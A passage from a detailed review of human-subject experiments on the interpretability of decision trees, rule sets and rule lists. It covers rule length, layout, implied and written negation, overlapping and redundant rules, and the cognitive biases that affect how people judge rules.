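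People took longer as the number of operations rose, and a few neural networks took them more than half an hour. Slack and colleagues state in general terms in their abstract that accuracy falls as operations increase, but their detailed results show a clear trend only for trees. They suggest that the operation counts for the other two models covered too narrow a range, or that some participants never understood those tasks. They also did not hold tree size constant. Long paths occur only in deep trees, so participants with the longest paths often had larger trees to read as well. Piltaver and colleagues separated path length from tree size, so their result is a better reason to think that path length itself matters.

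Slack's participants misread far more trees than the people who classified animals. The two groups differed in training, and "has feathers" is surely easier to follow than a test on an unnamed quantity such as −80. Because several things differed at once, we can't attribute the gap to any one of them.

With trees, people did as well on counterfactual questions about a changed case as on forward simulation. In the alien experiments, counterfactual questions were much harder than forward simulation. People using trees had already worked out the original answer and only had to find the new one, whereas those in the alien experiments had to say whether the answer would differ, which takes two simulations and a comparison.

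### Eighteen rules in four layouts

Yuan, Nov and Bertini varied only how the rules looked. They used a learner to produce 18 rules about diabetes from real data, with 8 features and at most 3 conditions per rule. In a pilot, participants paid little attention to the rules and answered from what they already knew about diabetes, so the team invented a disease and renamed the features after minerals such as calcium and magnesium. All values were low, medium or high. In the pilot, 18 rules had seemed neither too simple nor too complex, according to their shorter account of the experiment, *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021).

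One group read the rules as ordinary text. The other three saw them in a grid with one column per feature, which Yuan and colleagues call alignment. The medical rules look like this when aligned:

| Rule | Glucose | BMI | Age | Physically active | Under treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | over 154.5 | over 29.85 | | | | high |
| R2 | over 127.5 | | over 28.5 | no | | high |
| R3 | | over 41.2 | | | no | high |
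| Otherwise | | | | | | low |

A patient can still fit two rows here, so this is not a decision table of the kind Huysmans and colleagues used. The cells contained words in one of the three aligned groups, small coloured blocks in another, and both in the third. Each block's position showed low, medium or high.

Participants answered two kinds of multiple-choice question. In some, they worked from features to outcomes, for example by choosing the most common prediction among the rules that fit a person with high calcium. In others, they worked from outcomes to features, for example by choosing the most common value of magnesium among the rules that predict high risk. The team recruited 338 people and analysed the answers of 303.

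With plain text, both kinds of question took a little over 40 seconds on average. Alignment alone saved 18 seconds on questions about outcomes and 7 seconds on questions about features. Coloured blocks increased the savings to 19 and 11 seconds, so the extra benefit was mainly on questions about features. A mixture of words and blocks did no better than blocks alone, although the team had expected it to combine the strengths of both. Accuracy was high in every group and stayed within three percentage points of the text group's.

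The time saved on the first kind of question is about twice the time that eight extra rules added in the 2019 alien experiments. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a poor layout can waste as much time as many extra rules. Yuan and colleagues explain the effect by breaking each task into steps. Before readers can compare values, they have to find the rules that mention calcium. They have to search every line of text to do this, but in a grid they can scan one column. The grid takes up more space, however, and the conditions of a single rule may end up far apart on the page.

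People were no more confident with the familiar text than with the grids, which again surprised the team. The effort ratings are harder to interpret. Both papers report that the text took slightly more effort, but the shorter paper defines 5 as low effort and 1 as high, and on that scale the published differences would mean the text took less effort. The differences are small, at most 0.27 of a point.

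The savings may not carry over to a typical learned rule set. Comparing "low" with "high" is easier than comparing 127.5 with 154.5, and coloured blocks cannot show an exact number. The questions also asked people to count rules, which is different from working out the model's answer for a patient. As with the aliens, nobody could have spotted a medically wrong rule.

### What a checker has to read

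Someone who has to explain or dispute one decision needs the path. For the example patient, the path is R2, and a doctor can check its three conditions against the medical record in a few seconds, however many other rules the model has. A decision of "low risk" requires every rule to fail, so its path grows with the number of rules, even if most fail at the first condition.

Someone who has to approve the model needs to read all of it. Together, R3 and the default give low risk to a patient with a BMI of 45 and normal glucose if the patient is under treatment. A doctor might well object, since people are often under treatment because they are ill. A reviewer couldn't discover this from R2 or from any number of cases that R2 decides. If one patient in 200 is affected, a reviewer who examines 100 randomly chosen decisions has about a 61% chance of never meeting such a patient, but would see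 the problem at once by reading R3.

A short average path therefore does not make up for a model's large size when people need to check the model. The broad tasks in these experiments, such as comparing two models or finding an exception, were the most similar to checking a model, and those were the tasks people found hard. A real audit would be harder, because the experimenters told people what to look for.

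The work of an audit can also grow faster than the number of rules, because a checker has to compare rules in pairs to find where they overlap. Three rules make 3 pairs, but the 18 rules in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues make 153. A grid does not reduce the number of pairs, but it makes each comparison quicker. A checker can see immediately from the glucose column that R1 and R2 test glucose against different cut-offs. An inactive 50-year-old with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 fits both rules.

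## Crowdsourced judgments of short and long rules

People checking a rule set have to decide whether they believe each rule, and a rule that is quick to read is not always easy to believe. Fürnkranz and colleagues use this difference to question whether shorter rules make better explanations. They accept that short rules take less effort to read and that learners have to favour them to avoid overfitting, but argue that people may find a longer rule more convincing, all else being equal.

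They start from a distinction that Ryszard Michalski, an early researcher in machine learning, drew in 1983. A discriminative rule separates one class from the others as briefly as possible, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what members of the class have in common, for example that elephants are heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. The first rule is enough to pick out an elephant at the zoo, but someone who has never seen one would learn very little about the animal from it.

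The same data can produce both short and long rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues show two rule lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms, which a learner found using different scores. The usual score, which favours excluding edible mushrooms quickly, gave 11 rules with a total of 13 conditions. Most of these rules have a single condition, such as "odour is foul". The other score, which favours keeping as many poisonous mushrooms as possible at each step, gave 7 rules with a total of 35 conditions. Both lists cover 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Penalising the number of rules would favour the second list, while penalising the number of conditions would favour the first.

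To Fürnkranz and colleagues, the longer rules look more convincing. Others may disagree, since a foul smell is a familiar warning.

### Preferences in four domains

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the idea on CrowdFlower, a website for short paid tasks, with participants from the United States, Britain and Canada. Across five experiments, 390 people gave 2,958 judgments. They published the results in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2020.

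In the first experiment, participants saw a short and a long rule that covered a similar number of cases, and said which was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule did so if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. The team told participants that they did not need to check whether the rules were true, and had chosen topics that laypeople could follow but not reliably judge.

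The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation between −1 and 1 that is positive if people leaned towards the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

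Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.20 means that if we compare two judgments, the one with the greater advantage in length also shows the stronger preference about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for mushrooms. People therefore modestly preferred longer rules in two domains and had no clear preference for either length in the other two.

The mushroom result is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs of rules, so a few oddly worded rules could have strongly influenced it. The analysis also treats every judgment as independent, but 84 people supplied the 250 judgments on mushrooms, so the true p-values are probably larger than the published ones. Where people had no preference, they may have had little basis for choosing. For example, one traffic rule predicts a low risk of accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006.

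### Why an extra condition might convince people

Fürnkranz and colleagues look to psychology for explanations, starting with the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "A and B" to be likelier than A alone. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants about Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

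Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the answer that mentions feminism seems more likely. Likewise, a rule that gives four details about gills, stalk, ring and spores may sound more like a description of a real edible mushroom than a rule that mentions only a smell of anise.

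The comparison with Linda is limited because adding a condition to a rule can make its conclusion more probable, while adding a detail to a description of Linda can never make the description more probable. In the first section's invented data for R2, 60% of patients with glucose over 127.5 fell ill, rising to 85% (45 of 53) when the rule also required age over 28.5 and no physical activity. It is therefore not a fallacy to expect a longer rule to be right more often. The experiment mostly used pairs of rules with similar accuracy, so the extra conditions improved accuracy little, but participants did not see the accuracy figures and could not have known this.

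People may also misread "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests include friends who are not colleagues. A reader who understands "and" this way in a rule will think that each extra condition adds cases, when it actually excludes some. The rules in the experiment stated that all the conditions had to hold at once, but Fürnkranz and colleagues ran a follow-up to check whether people had understood this.

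A second group judged the same rules after passing extra test questions. In each, one of the two rules had conditions that could not both be true, as if a mushroom's cap had to be both flat and conical, and the correct answer was to prefer the other rule. With these questions added, the share of people who failed the opening quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for those about mushrooms.

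Among people who passed the extra questions, the preference for longer rules about cities disappeared (τ = −0.03). For mushrooms it remained, with τ falling from 0.37 to 0.28, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Misreading "and" may therefore explain the preference for longer rules about cities but not about mushrooms. Even for cities this is uncertain, because the questions would also have removed people who were rushing, and those who remained may have judged differently because they read more carefully in general.

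### One convincing condition

A longer rule also has more chances to include something that the reader finds convincing. If each condition independently has a 20% chance of seeming relevant to a reader, a rule with four conditions has a 59% chance of containing at least one that does.

Fürnkranz and colleagues had other participants rate how relevant the conditions were. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule with the more relevant conditions, whether the team compared the rules' average relevance (τ = 0.29) or only the most relevant condition in each (τ = 0.31). For mushrooms, where participants rated features such as odour instead of whole conditions, the correlation was 0.27 for the most relevant feature but −0.11 for the average. One highly relevant condition seems to be enough to make a rule plausible, even if the rest are less relevant.

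People may also like long rules for some unrelated reason, which would produce the same two correlations in the mushroom data. Adding conditions to a rule tends to raise the highest rating among its conditions and, if the added ones are weak, to lower the average.

Familiarity could similarly make long rules seem more plausible, because a long rule is more likely to mention something familiar. For example, people in the West tend to say that Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard of Hong Kong, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. The team estimated familiarity from the links between Wikipedia articles and found no significant correlation with plausibility. This is weak evidence against the idea, because links are only a rough guide to what a participant recognises.

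People also seem to find a rule more convincing when its conditions belong together. In earlier work by the same researchers, people tended to trust a rule that explained a city's quality of life by its status as a European capital of culture and its many book publishers. They trusted it less when the second condition was about airlines founded there.

### How many cases support a rule

Rule learners usually report two figures with each rule. Suppose that a cases fit both the conditions and the conclusion, and b cases fit the conditions but not the conclusion. Then

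confidence = a / (a + b)

and support is a, or a as a share of all cases. Confidence tells the reader how often the rule was right, and support how much evidence lies behind it.

In one pair of film rules, the shorter rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films. It was right for 518 of 995 films, a confidence of 52%. The longer rule covered only English-language films released in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53%. With so few films, the second figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the one-point difference is no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate.

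When participants saw these figures for 32 pairs of film rules, they leaned towards the rule with the higher confidence (τ = 0.24). Support made no significant difference (τ = −0.08), a pattern psychologists call insensitivity to sample size. Adding a condition to a rule usually raises its confidence and lowers its support, as in R2, where support fell from 60 cases to 45. People who see both numbers but use only confidence will therefore tend to favour long rules that rest on few cases.

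Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, discuss this and 19 other biases that could affect how people read rules. They suggest giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", instead of percentages, because people make fewer errors of judgment with counts. The film experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would help, since its participants saw both and still ignored support. Nearly all the evidence in the review comes from general psychology, and Kliegr and colleagues call for experiments on machine learning.

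### Larger models and fuller explanations

One of two earlier studies often cited in support of larger models is by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011). As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, the study asked 100 students to compare pairs of models, which were decision trees and rule models. The students considered the larger models more understandable for data on employment agreements, but the smaller ones more understandable for data on fitting contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson explain that the students knew something about employment, so the extra steps made sense to them, but knew little about contact lenses. This is plausible, but two data sets differ in many ways besides how familiar they are. The students also only gave opinions, so the study does not show that they could use the larger models better.

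The other study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), measured understanding more directly. Its 17 participants received song recommendations with explanations on paper. The explanations differed in how truthfully they described the system (soundness) and how much of it they covered (completeness). The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements about the system and subtracting incorrect ones.

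Three of the four highest scores came from people with the most truthful and complete explanations. Most people who received a middle version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to strike the best balance. Another version covered the whole system but explained the choice of each song by a single feature. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw this version, and one of them could not understand why loudness kept coming up.

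However, Kulesza and colleagues varied only the explanation, not the size of the model. Everyone received song recommendations from the same kind of system, which used 100 decision trees. Only the two most complete explanations included an overview of the whole system, so some of the higher scores may reflect facts that people had just read. With four or five people per explanation, the differences could also be due to chance. For rule sets, the study is a reason to show readers the whole model instead of a simplified summary, but not to learn longer rules.

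### Reading too much into an explanation

Even people who understand an explanation may draw conclusions that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for a model that predicted disease risk. The model was a decision tree for half the participants and a logistic regression for the rest. For each explanation, they answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" to one statement that it could settle and one that it could not.

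| Explanation | Correct on what it did show |
|---|---|
| Plot of how two features affect one person's result | 85% |
| Chart of how important each feature is | 68% |
| Example of a change that would alter the result | 53% |
| The full model | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanations could not settle. Even with the best of the four explanations, the example of a change, only 39% correctly answered "cannot infer", barely more than the third expected from guessing. Many people thought the importance chart showed whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, but it showed only how much the model relied on each feature. Those who drew unwarranted conclusions from the chart or the full model were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

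Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their results only partly support this. People did significantly better on the unanswerable statements with the example of a change than with any of the other three explanations. The comparisons with the plot and the chart fit the conclusion. But people understood the full model no better than the example and still read too much into it more often, so a model can evidently be both hard to follow and easy to over-interpret.

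The study did not include rule sets, but people reading them might make similar mistakes. Participants tended to assume that the first feature in a decision tree was the most important, and a reader of R2 might assume the same about glucose. The reader might also conclude that exercise would make the patient healthier, when the rule shows only that exercise would change the model's answer.

### Accepting, applying and checking the same rule

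The people who preferred long rules about mushrooms never had to use them to classify one. Their preference doesn't conflict with the slower responses to larger rule sets in the alien experiments, because the two kinds of experiment measured different things. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey of animal trees, people who had spent some time using trees preferred one with 4 leaves to one with 10, so using a model may change what people like about it.

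Kliegr and colleagues point out that a person who finds a rule plausible has not necessarily understood it correctly. They describe an experiment by Peter Wason in which people saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers increase, but many people missed it, apparently because they tried sequences that fitted their own guess instead of ones that might refute it. Someone who finds a rule plausible may check it in the same way, by thinking of cases that fit, and so fail to notice if it is wrong.

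*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Those explanations were ordinary prose, so the result may not carry over to rules.

Researchers could use the same pairs of rules to measure how readily people accept a rule, how well they use it and how well they check it. Each participant would see either the short or the long rule from a pair, rate its plausibility, classify some mushrooms with it, and rate it again. Participants would then look for errors in a new set of rules, some of which misclassified poisonous mushrooms as edible.

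If people accepted the long rules more readily but took longer to apply them and missed just as many errors, the extra conditions would make the rules more persuasive but no safer. Lengthening learned rules to increase acceptance would then do harm. If people caught more errors in the long rules, perhaps because each condition gave them something else to check against what they knew, the slower reading would be worth the extra time, and a penalty on length could make models harder to check. If the preference for long rules disappeared after people had used them, ratings from people who had only read the rules would be a poor guide to which rules to adopt. Participants would need to know something about mushrooms to recognise the errors.

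## Rule lists and the conditions they leave unstated

The people who compared long and short rules could see every condition in them. In a rule list, each "else if" also means "and no earlier rule applied", so a rule with two printed conditions may depend on several more.

### What "else if" adds to a rule

The three medical rules of the first section all led to "high risk", so their order made no difference. Suppose that R2 now leads to "low risk", which is medically odd but makes the order matter:

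- R1: if glucose is over 154.5 and BMI is over 29.85, then high risk.
- R2: else if glucose is over 127.5 and age is over 28.5 and the patient is not physically active, then low risk.
- R3: else if BMI is over 41.2 and the patient is not under treatment, then high risk.
- Else: low risk.

The example patient is 45 years old, inactive and untreated, with a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 31. If the BMI were 45 instead, the patient would meet both conditions of R3 but still get "low risk", because R2 comes first. If R3 came before R2, the patient would get "high risk".

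R3 therefore applies only if its own two conditions hold and both earlier rules fail. R1 fails if either of its two conditions fails, and R2 fails if any of its three does. Pairing one failed condition from R1 with one from R2 gives 2 × 3 = 6 unstated combinations, at least one of which must be true for R3 to apply.

Some of the six turn out to be impossible. Anybody with a BMI over 41.2 also has one over 29.85, so R1 can fail only on glucose, and three combinations drop out. In full, R3 applies to untreated people with a BMI over 41.2 who also meet one of these descriptions:

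- their glucose is 127.5 or less;
- their glucose is 154.5 or less and they are aged 28.5 or under;
- their glucose is 154.5 or less and they are physically active.

To work this out, a reader has to compare cut-offs across all three rules. The default is harder to work out because it applies when R1, R2 and R3 all fail, which gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of one failed condition from each rule. Four of these are special cases of others, which leaves eight.

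A later rule in a list applies only when every earlier rule has failed to match, so the combinations of unstated conditions multiply down the list. If every rule has three conditions, each earlier rule can fail in three ways, which gives the tenth rule 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations before simplification. The default of a rule set expands in the same way because it applies only when no rule matches.

The unstated conditions matter to a reader who asks which patients in general get a certain answer, but someone applying the list to a single case can mostly ignore them.

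### Describing a disease from a set or a list

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) put that general question to 47 students in a Stanford data-mining course who already knew how "and", "or" and "if-then-else" work. Each student saw one of two models that assign each patient one of six diseases. One was a rule set learned by the researchers' own method, and the other was a rule list learned by an earlier method called Bayesian decision lists.

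Ten true-or-false questions gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether one could be absolutely sure that the patient had a particular disease. In two more questions, students used their own words to describe the patients with a given disease. Two people marked each description, and the analysis left out the roughly 11% on which they disagreed.

| Task | Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
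| True or false | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Time per question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Description | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Time, correct answers only | 113 s | 397 s |
| Description | Words, correct answers only | 31 | 121 |

The gap in correct descriptions is far too large to be due to chance. The figures for the time and length of the list descriptions are much less certain, because only about seven of those descriptions were correct, judging by the published margins of error.

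Students made mistakes with both models, such as describing only one rule when several led to the same disease. With the list, they also forgot that the earlier rules had to fail, or used one disease to define another, for example by writing that a patient without lung cancer probably had depression. These additional mistakes are good evidence that implied negation caused some of the difficulty.

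The experiment does not show how much of the difference was due to rule order, because the two models came from different learning algorithms and contained different rules. The set had 12 rules covering all six diseases, while the list had 11 and left two rare blood cancers to the default. Yuan and colleagues summarise the result as an advantage of "if-then" over "if-then-else", which is a more specific conclusion than the design supports.

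We can't tell which model was longer. The paper reports an average rule length of 3.17 conditions for the set and 8.46 for the list, and says the list figure also counts the conditions of all earlier rules. If so, the list had only about 1.4 printed conditions per rule, fewer than the set. But the paper also reports an average of 8.60 for another list with 32 rules, which would average at least 16.5 when counted this way, even with one condition per rule. At least one of the list figures must therefore have been counted differently. If 8.46 is the average number of printed conditions, students with the list had more than twice as much to read.

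The marking may also have favoured the set, because a correct description of a list had to include the earlier rules that did not apply and was therefore longer. A set also needs an unstated way to choose between two matching rules, but the marking guidelines do not cover this. In the example set that Lakkaraju and colleagues print, a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a raised BMI matches one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes, so nobody could be "absolutely sure" of either from the printed rules.

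A fairer test would compare a rule list with an equivalent rule set, made by writing out the list's unstated conditions. The list might do better, since some experiments have found that people read an "else" branch faster than a written "not".

### What lists have in their favour

Rule lists can be much shorter than rule sets that classify the same items in the same way. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with eight items, five yes/no features called A to E, and two classes. The list is: if A, then yes; else if B, then no; else if C, then yes; else no. Its size is 7, counting both conditions and conclusions.

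The smallest rule set for the same items has a size of 11. One set of that size is:

- if A, then yes;
- if C and not B, then yes;
- if B and not A, then no;
- if not A and not C, then no.

The set contains four written negations. The list leaves them unwritten but still implies them through the order of its rules, because each rule applies only when no earlier rule does.

A list also never gives two answers, and a reader whose case matches the first rule can stop there. Yu and colleagues measured this benefit by counting what a reader needs to explain one answer. For a list, they count the conditions in every rule up to and including the one that matches, plus one for the conclusion. In the medical list, the total is 3 for a match with R1 and 8 for a match with R3. For a set, they usually count only the matching rule.

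One study compared optimal rule lists and rule sets on 71 data sets. When the models had to classify all the training cases correctly, the lists were far smaller, with an average size of 9.1 against 23.3, but explaining one answer took 7.0 items with a list and 3.3 with a set. When the learner could trade accuracy for size, the lists were still smaller (2.4 against 6.9) and their explanations were also shorter (2.1 items against 3.4).

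The second result is weaker than it looks, because a list needs a size of at least 3 (one condition and two conclusions) to give two different answers. With an average size of 2.4, at least three in ten of these lists must have given everybody the same answer. The first comparison is a better guide to models people would use, and it shows that the list is easier to print but the set is easier to quote from.

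### When two rules in a set disagree

Sets have that advantage only when the matching rules agree. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, argue that most rule sets contain a hidden order. In their example, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening departures from large hubs a 35% chance. A flight leaving a large hub at 18:30 on a snowy 20 December matches both rules.

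Many learners settle such conflicts by ranking the rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues rank them by F1 score, which combines how often a rule is right with what share of the cases in its class it catches. If the snow rule ranks higher, the hub rule has the unstated condition "unless a higher-ranked rule also applies". Yang and van Leeuwen consider such a ranking harder to trace than a list, because the reader can see the order of a list but not the ranking. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' three data sets, between 14% and 22% of cases needed either the tie-break or the default.

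In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) use the term "negative overlap" for cases where two rules with different conclusions can apply to the same case. If R2 is changed to "low risk" and the medical rules are read as a set, an inactive 50-year-old with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 fits both R1, for high risk, and R2, for low risk. R2 and R3 can also conflict. R1 and R3 overlap too, but this is harmless because they have the same conclusion.

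Siala and colleagues used a logic solver to check every pair of rules with different conclusions to see whether a single case could fit both. In rule sets from Orange, a widely used data-mining toolkit, about 50% of such pairs overlapped. The figure was 99% for Boomer, where overlap is expected because the method is designed to add up the votes of many rules.

These percentages refer to pairs of rules, so they do not mean that half of all patients would get conflicting answers. The solver counts a pair even if hardly anybody would fit both rules. The Orange sets were also large, at 175 rules on average, and no rule had more than about three conditions. Such short rules are likely to overlap because each one places no limit on most features.

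Checking for overlap only in the training data has the opposite weakness. Lakkaraju and colleagues penalise overlap among the training cases, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that two conflicting rules can still apply to a new case.

Yang and van Leeuwen propose a way to handle overlap without ranking the rules. For a flight that fits both rules, their model predicts the share of delays among all past flights that fit one rule or the other, or both. Suppose that 72 of 100 snow flights and 140 of 400 hub flights were late, and that 20 flights were in both groups, 12 of them late. The model then predicts a 42% chance of delay (200 of 480), although 60% of the flights that fit both rules were late. The method therefore works properly only if overlapping rules roughly agree, which the learner's score encourages. Yang and van Leeuwen judge interpretability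 by the number of conditions and by how well each rule's probabilities hold up on new data. These measures do not show whether people understand this use of "or".

### Conditions that make no difference

A rule can also contain a condition that it does not need. Siala and colleagues call a condition locally redundant if the rest of its own rule already guarantees it. In "BMI over 41.2 and BMI over 29.85", the second condition adds nothing.

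A condition is globally redundant if dropping it would add only cases for which other rules already reach the same conclusion. The decision tree for the original medical rules, in which R2 still meant high risk, contains an example. Its first test is whether glucose is over 127.5, so one path reads "glucose not over 127.5, BMI over 41.2, not under treatment: high risk". The glucose condition is redundant because an untreated patient with that BMI is at high risk at any glucose level. It appears only because every path includes the tree's first test.

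Redundant conditions were common in trees and rare in rule sets. Siala and colleagues found global redundancy in 175 of 196 scikit-learn classification trees, where it affected 33% of the conditions on average. The analysis of another 21 trees ran out of time. In trees from a learner that searches for the optimum, the share was 10%. In the Orange and Boomer rule sets, the share of redundant conditions rounded to zero, although 42 of the 180 Boomer models contained at least one rule that was redundant as a whole. The complaint about padded rules therefore applies mainly to rules read off a tree.

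### Why the matching rule may not explain the answer

A doctor who finds the rule that matches a patient will naturally give it as the reason for the answer. Siala and colleagues work out when this is justified. If the matching rule overlaps no rule with a different conclusion, its conditions guarantee the answer whatever the patient's other features are. If the set also contains no redundant conditions, a person can read a correct explanation from the rule without a computer.

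When rules conflict, the matching rule doesn't state everything the answer depends on. A doctor might use R3 to explain a "high risk" answer, saying that the patient is untreated and has a BMI over 41.2. Another patient could share both facts but get "low risk" because they also fit R2, which the tie-break prefers. Redundant conditions, by contrast, suggest that the answer depends on something it doesn't. A patient who hears that normal glucose was part of the reason for a "high risk" answer may wonder what would happen if it rose, even though the answer would stay the same.

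In a list, the problem arises for any rule that follows a rule with a different conclusion. The original example patient, with a BMI of 31, matches R2 and gets "low risk". R2's three conditions do not guarantee that answer, because the same patient with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would still meet those conditions but would match R1 first. The doctor has to add the condition that glucose is no higher than 154.5.

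Even this corrected reason wrongly suggests that being inactive keeps the patient at low risk. If the patient took up exercise, R2 would fail, R3 would fail on BMI, and the default would again give "low risk". The list classifies everyone with a glucose of 154.5 or less and a BMI of 41.2 or less as low risk, whatever their age or activity. To find that shorter reason, the doctor has to read the rules after the match as well as those before it.

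Marques-Silva and Ignatiev tested a simple way to explain a rule list's answer by hand, which is to take the matching rule and add the first failed condition from each earlier rule. They used a computer to apply this method to lists from the learner CN2, then removed every condition that was not needed for the answer. On the worst data sets, this removed about half of the conditions in an average explanation.

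A developer can find the conflicts in a rule set before a doctor sees it. For the Orange rule sets, the solver took 76 seconds on average to find every conflicting pair, although 12 of the 127 sets exceeded the one-hour limit. Printing those pairs beside the rules, with the tie-break's answer for each, would show readers the unstated order of the rules.

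## Experiments on written negation

A rule can also contain an explicit negation. In the medical rule set of the first section, R2 applies only to patients who are not physically active, and R3 only to those who are not under treatment. A penalty on size treats these conditions like any others, but Kliegr and colleagues advise against negation because it takes more effort to read and people may forget the "not". The evidence for these effects comes mostly from psychology and software engineering.

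### When a negative sentence is hard

The British psychologist Peter Wason began this line of research. In an experiment he published in 1959, people completed affirmative and negative sentences about simple coloured displays, and took longer over the negative ones. His former students Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003) describe his 1961 work in their obituary, *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*. He used sentences such as "__ is not an odd number", and people who could explain their method said they had got rid of the negative, for instance by reading "not odd" as "even".

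In 1963 Wason and Sheila Jones asked people to judge whether statements about numbers were true. People judged affirmative statements faster when they were true ("8 is even") than when they were false ("7 is even"). They judged negative statements more slowly when they were true ("7 is not even") than when they were false ("8 is not even"). A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, so every negated condition in a matching rule is a true negative, the kind of statement that took people longest to judge. If the result carries over to rules, a negated condition slows readers most in the rule that decides the case.

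Wason's explanation was that people normally use negatives to correct a mistake. Somebody who says "the train isn't late" implies there was some reason to think it was. In a 1965 experiment, people completed a sentence saying that one circle was not red. They did this faster when all the other circles were red, since a reader might then expect this one to be red too.

In 1972 Philip Johnson-Laird and J. M. Tridgell found that a negative can be easier than an affirmative if it denies something already mentioned. Suppose we are told that a patient either smokes or is diabetic, and then that the patient is not diabetic. It follows that the patient smokes. People found this kind of inference easier than one in which an affirmative makes the denial, as when we are told that the patient either smokes or is not diabetic, and then that the patient is diabetic. However, Breheny (2020), in *Verifying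 negative sentences*, notes that theories based on context have not satisfactorily explained why true negatives take longer to verify than false ones.

A "not" in a learned rule rarely corrects something the reader already expects. The learner added "not physically active" to R2 to reduce errors, and nothing earlier in the rule suggests that the patient exercises. R3 may be an exception for some readers. A doctor who reads "BMI is over 41.2" may expect the patient to be under treatment, and the next condition is that the patient is not. Specialists might therefore find some learned negatives easier to understand than readers without such expectations do, but only where a rule contradicts something the specialists would have assumed.

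### Three variables and up to three "nots"

In the most detailed experiment on "not" in formal conditions, Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024, *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*) showed 205 professional developers short pieces of Python code and asked whether each would print A or B. One program stated that an object was not green, was not a card and was a circle. It printed A if the object was green, or was a card, or was not a circle, and otherwise B. All three conditions are false, so the answer is B. The team used colours and shapes so that nobody could guess the answer from everyday knowledge.

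Every condition in the first part of the experiment joined three variables with either "and" or "or", and up to three of the variables had a "not". The team chose the values so that people had to read to the end. With "and", for example, the first two terms were always true. R2 has the same form as one of these conditions, with only its third term negated, and a reader checking the example patient also has to go through all three terms.

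The experiment used 16 programs, which combined zero to three "nots" with two connectives and two outcomes, and each developer saw a random eight. Most programs took only 10 to 20 seconds and the developers nearly always answered correctly, so the analysis compares times. Conditions with one "not" took longer than those with none, and those with two took longer still (p below 0.001 in both comparisons). A third "not" made no significant difference (p = 0.076), though developers were slightly faster with three than with two.

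Baron and colleagues attribute this to regularity. A condition with a "not" on all three variables or on none has a uniform pattern, while one with one or two "nots" is mixed. They suggest that the uniform pattern makes up for the extra "not". In support, they report that people were faster with the uniform conditions than with the mixed ones, although both groups average 1.5 "nots".

That comparison adds little to the earlier results. Conditions with three "nots" took about as long as those with two, and conditions with none were faster than those with one, so the uniform group was bound to be faster. The times would look the same if people got used to reversing values, so that each further "not" added less time. Conditions with four variables could separate the two explanations. A third "not" would still leave a mixture there, so it should slow people down if regularity matters. An effect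 of regularity would be a problem for rule learners, because they choose conditions one at a time and seldom produce a rule in which every condition has a "not".

When the condition had "or" and no "not", it made no difference whether it came out true or false, but with one "not", the developers were faster when it came out true. Baron and colleagues think it helps when the "not" and a change in truth value fall on the same part of the condition. A simpler explanation may be that the developers also had to keep track of the variables' values. In the faster programs all three were "false", which is easier to remember than a mixture.

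*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) supports the later use of time as a measure. It compared common measures of how hard code is to understand with judgments on which experts agreed, and the time people took to work out a program's output was the best single measure. However, Baron and colleagues report their times as curves and p-values, without the average time added by each "not", so we can't compare that with the second or so that each extra rule added in the later alien experiments. Their participants were also used to "not" (of the 162 who gave their experience, 69 had been programming for more than ten years), so a doctor might well need longer.

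### The same condition in different words

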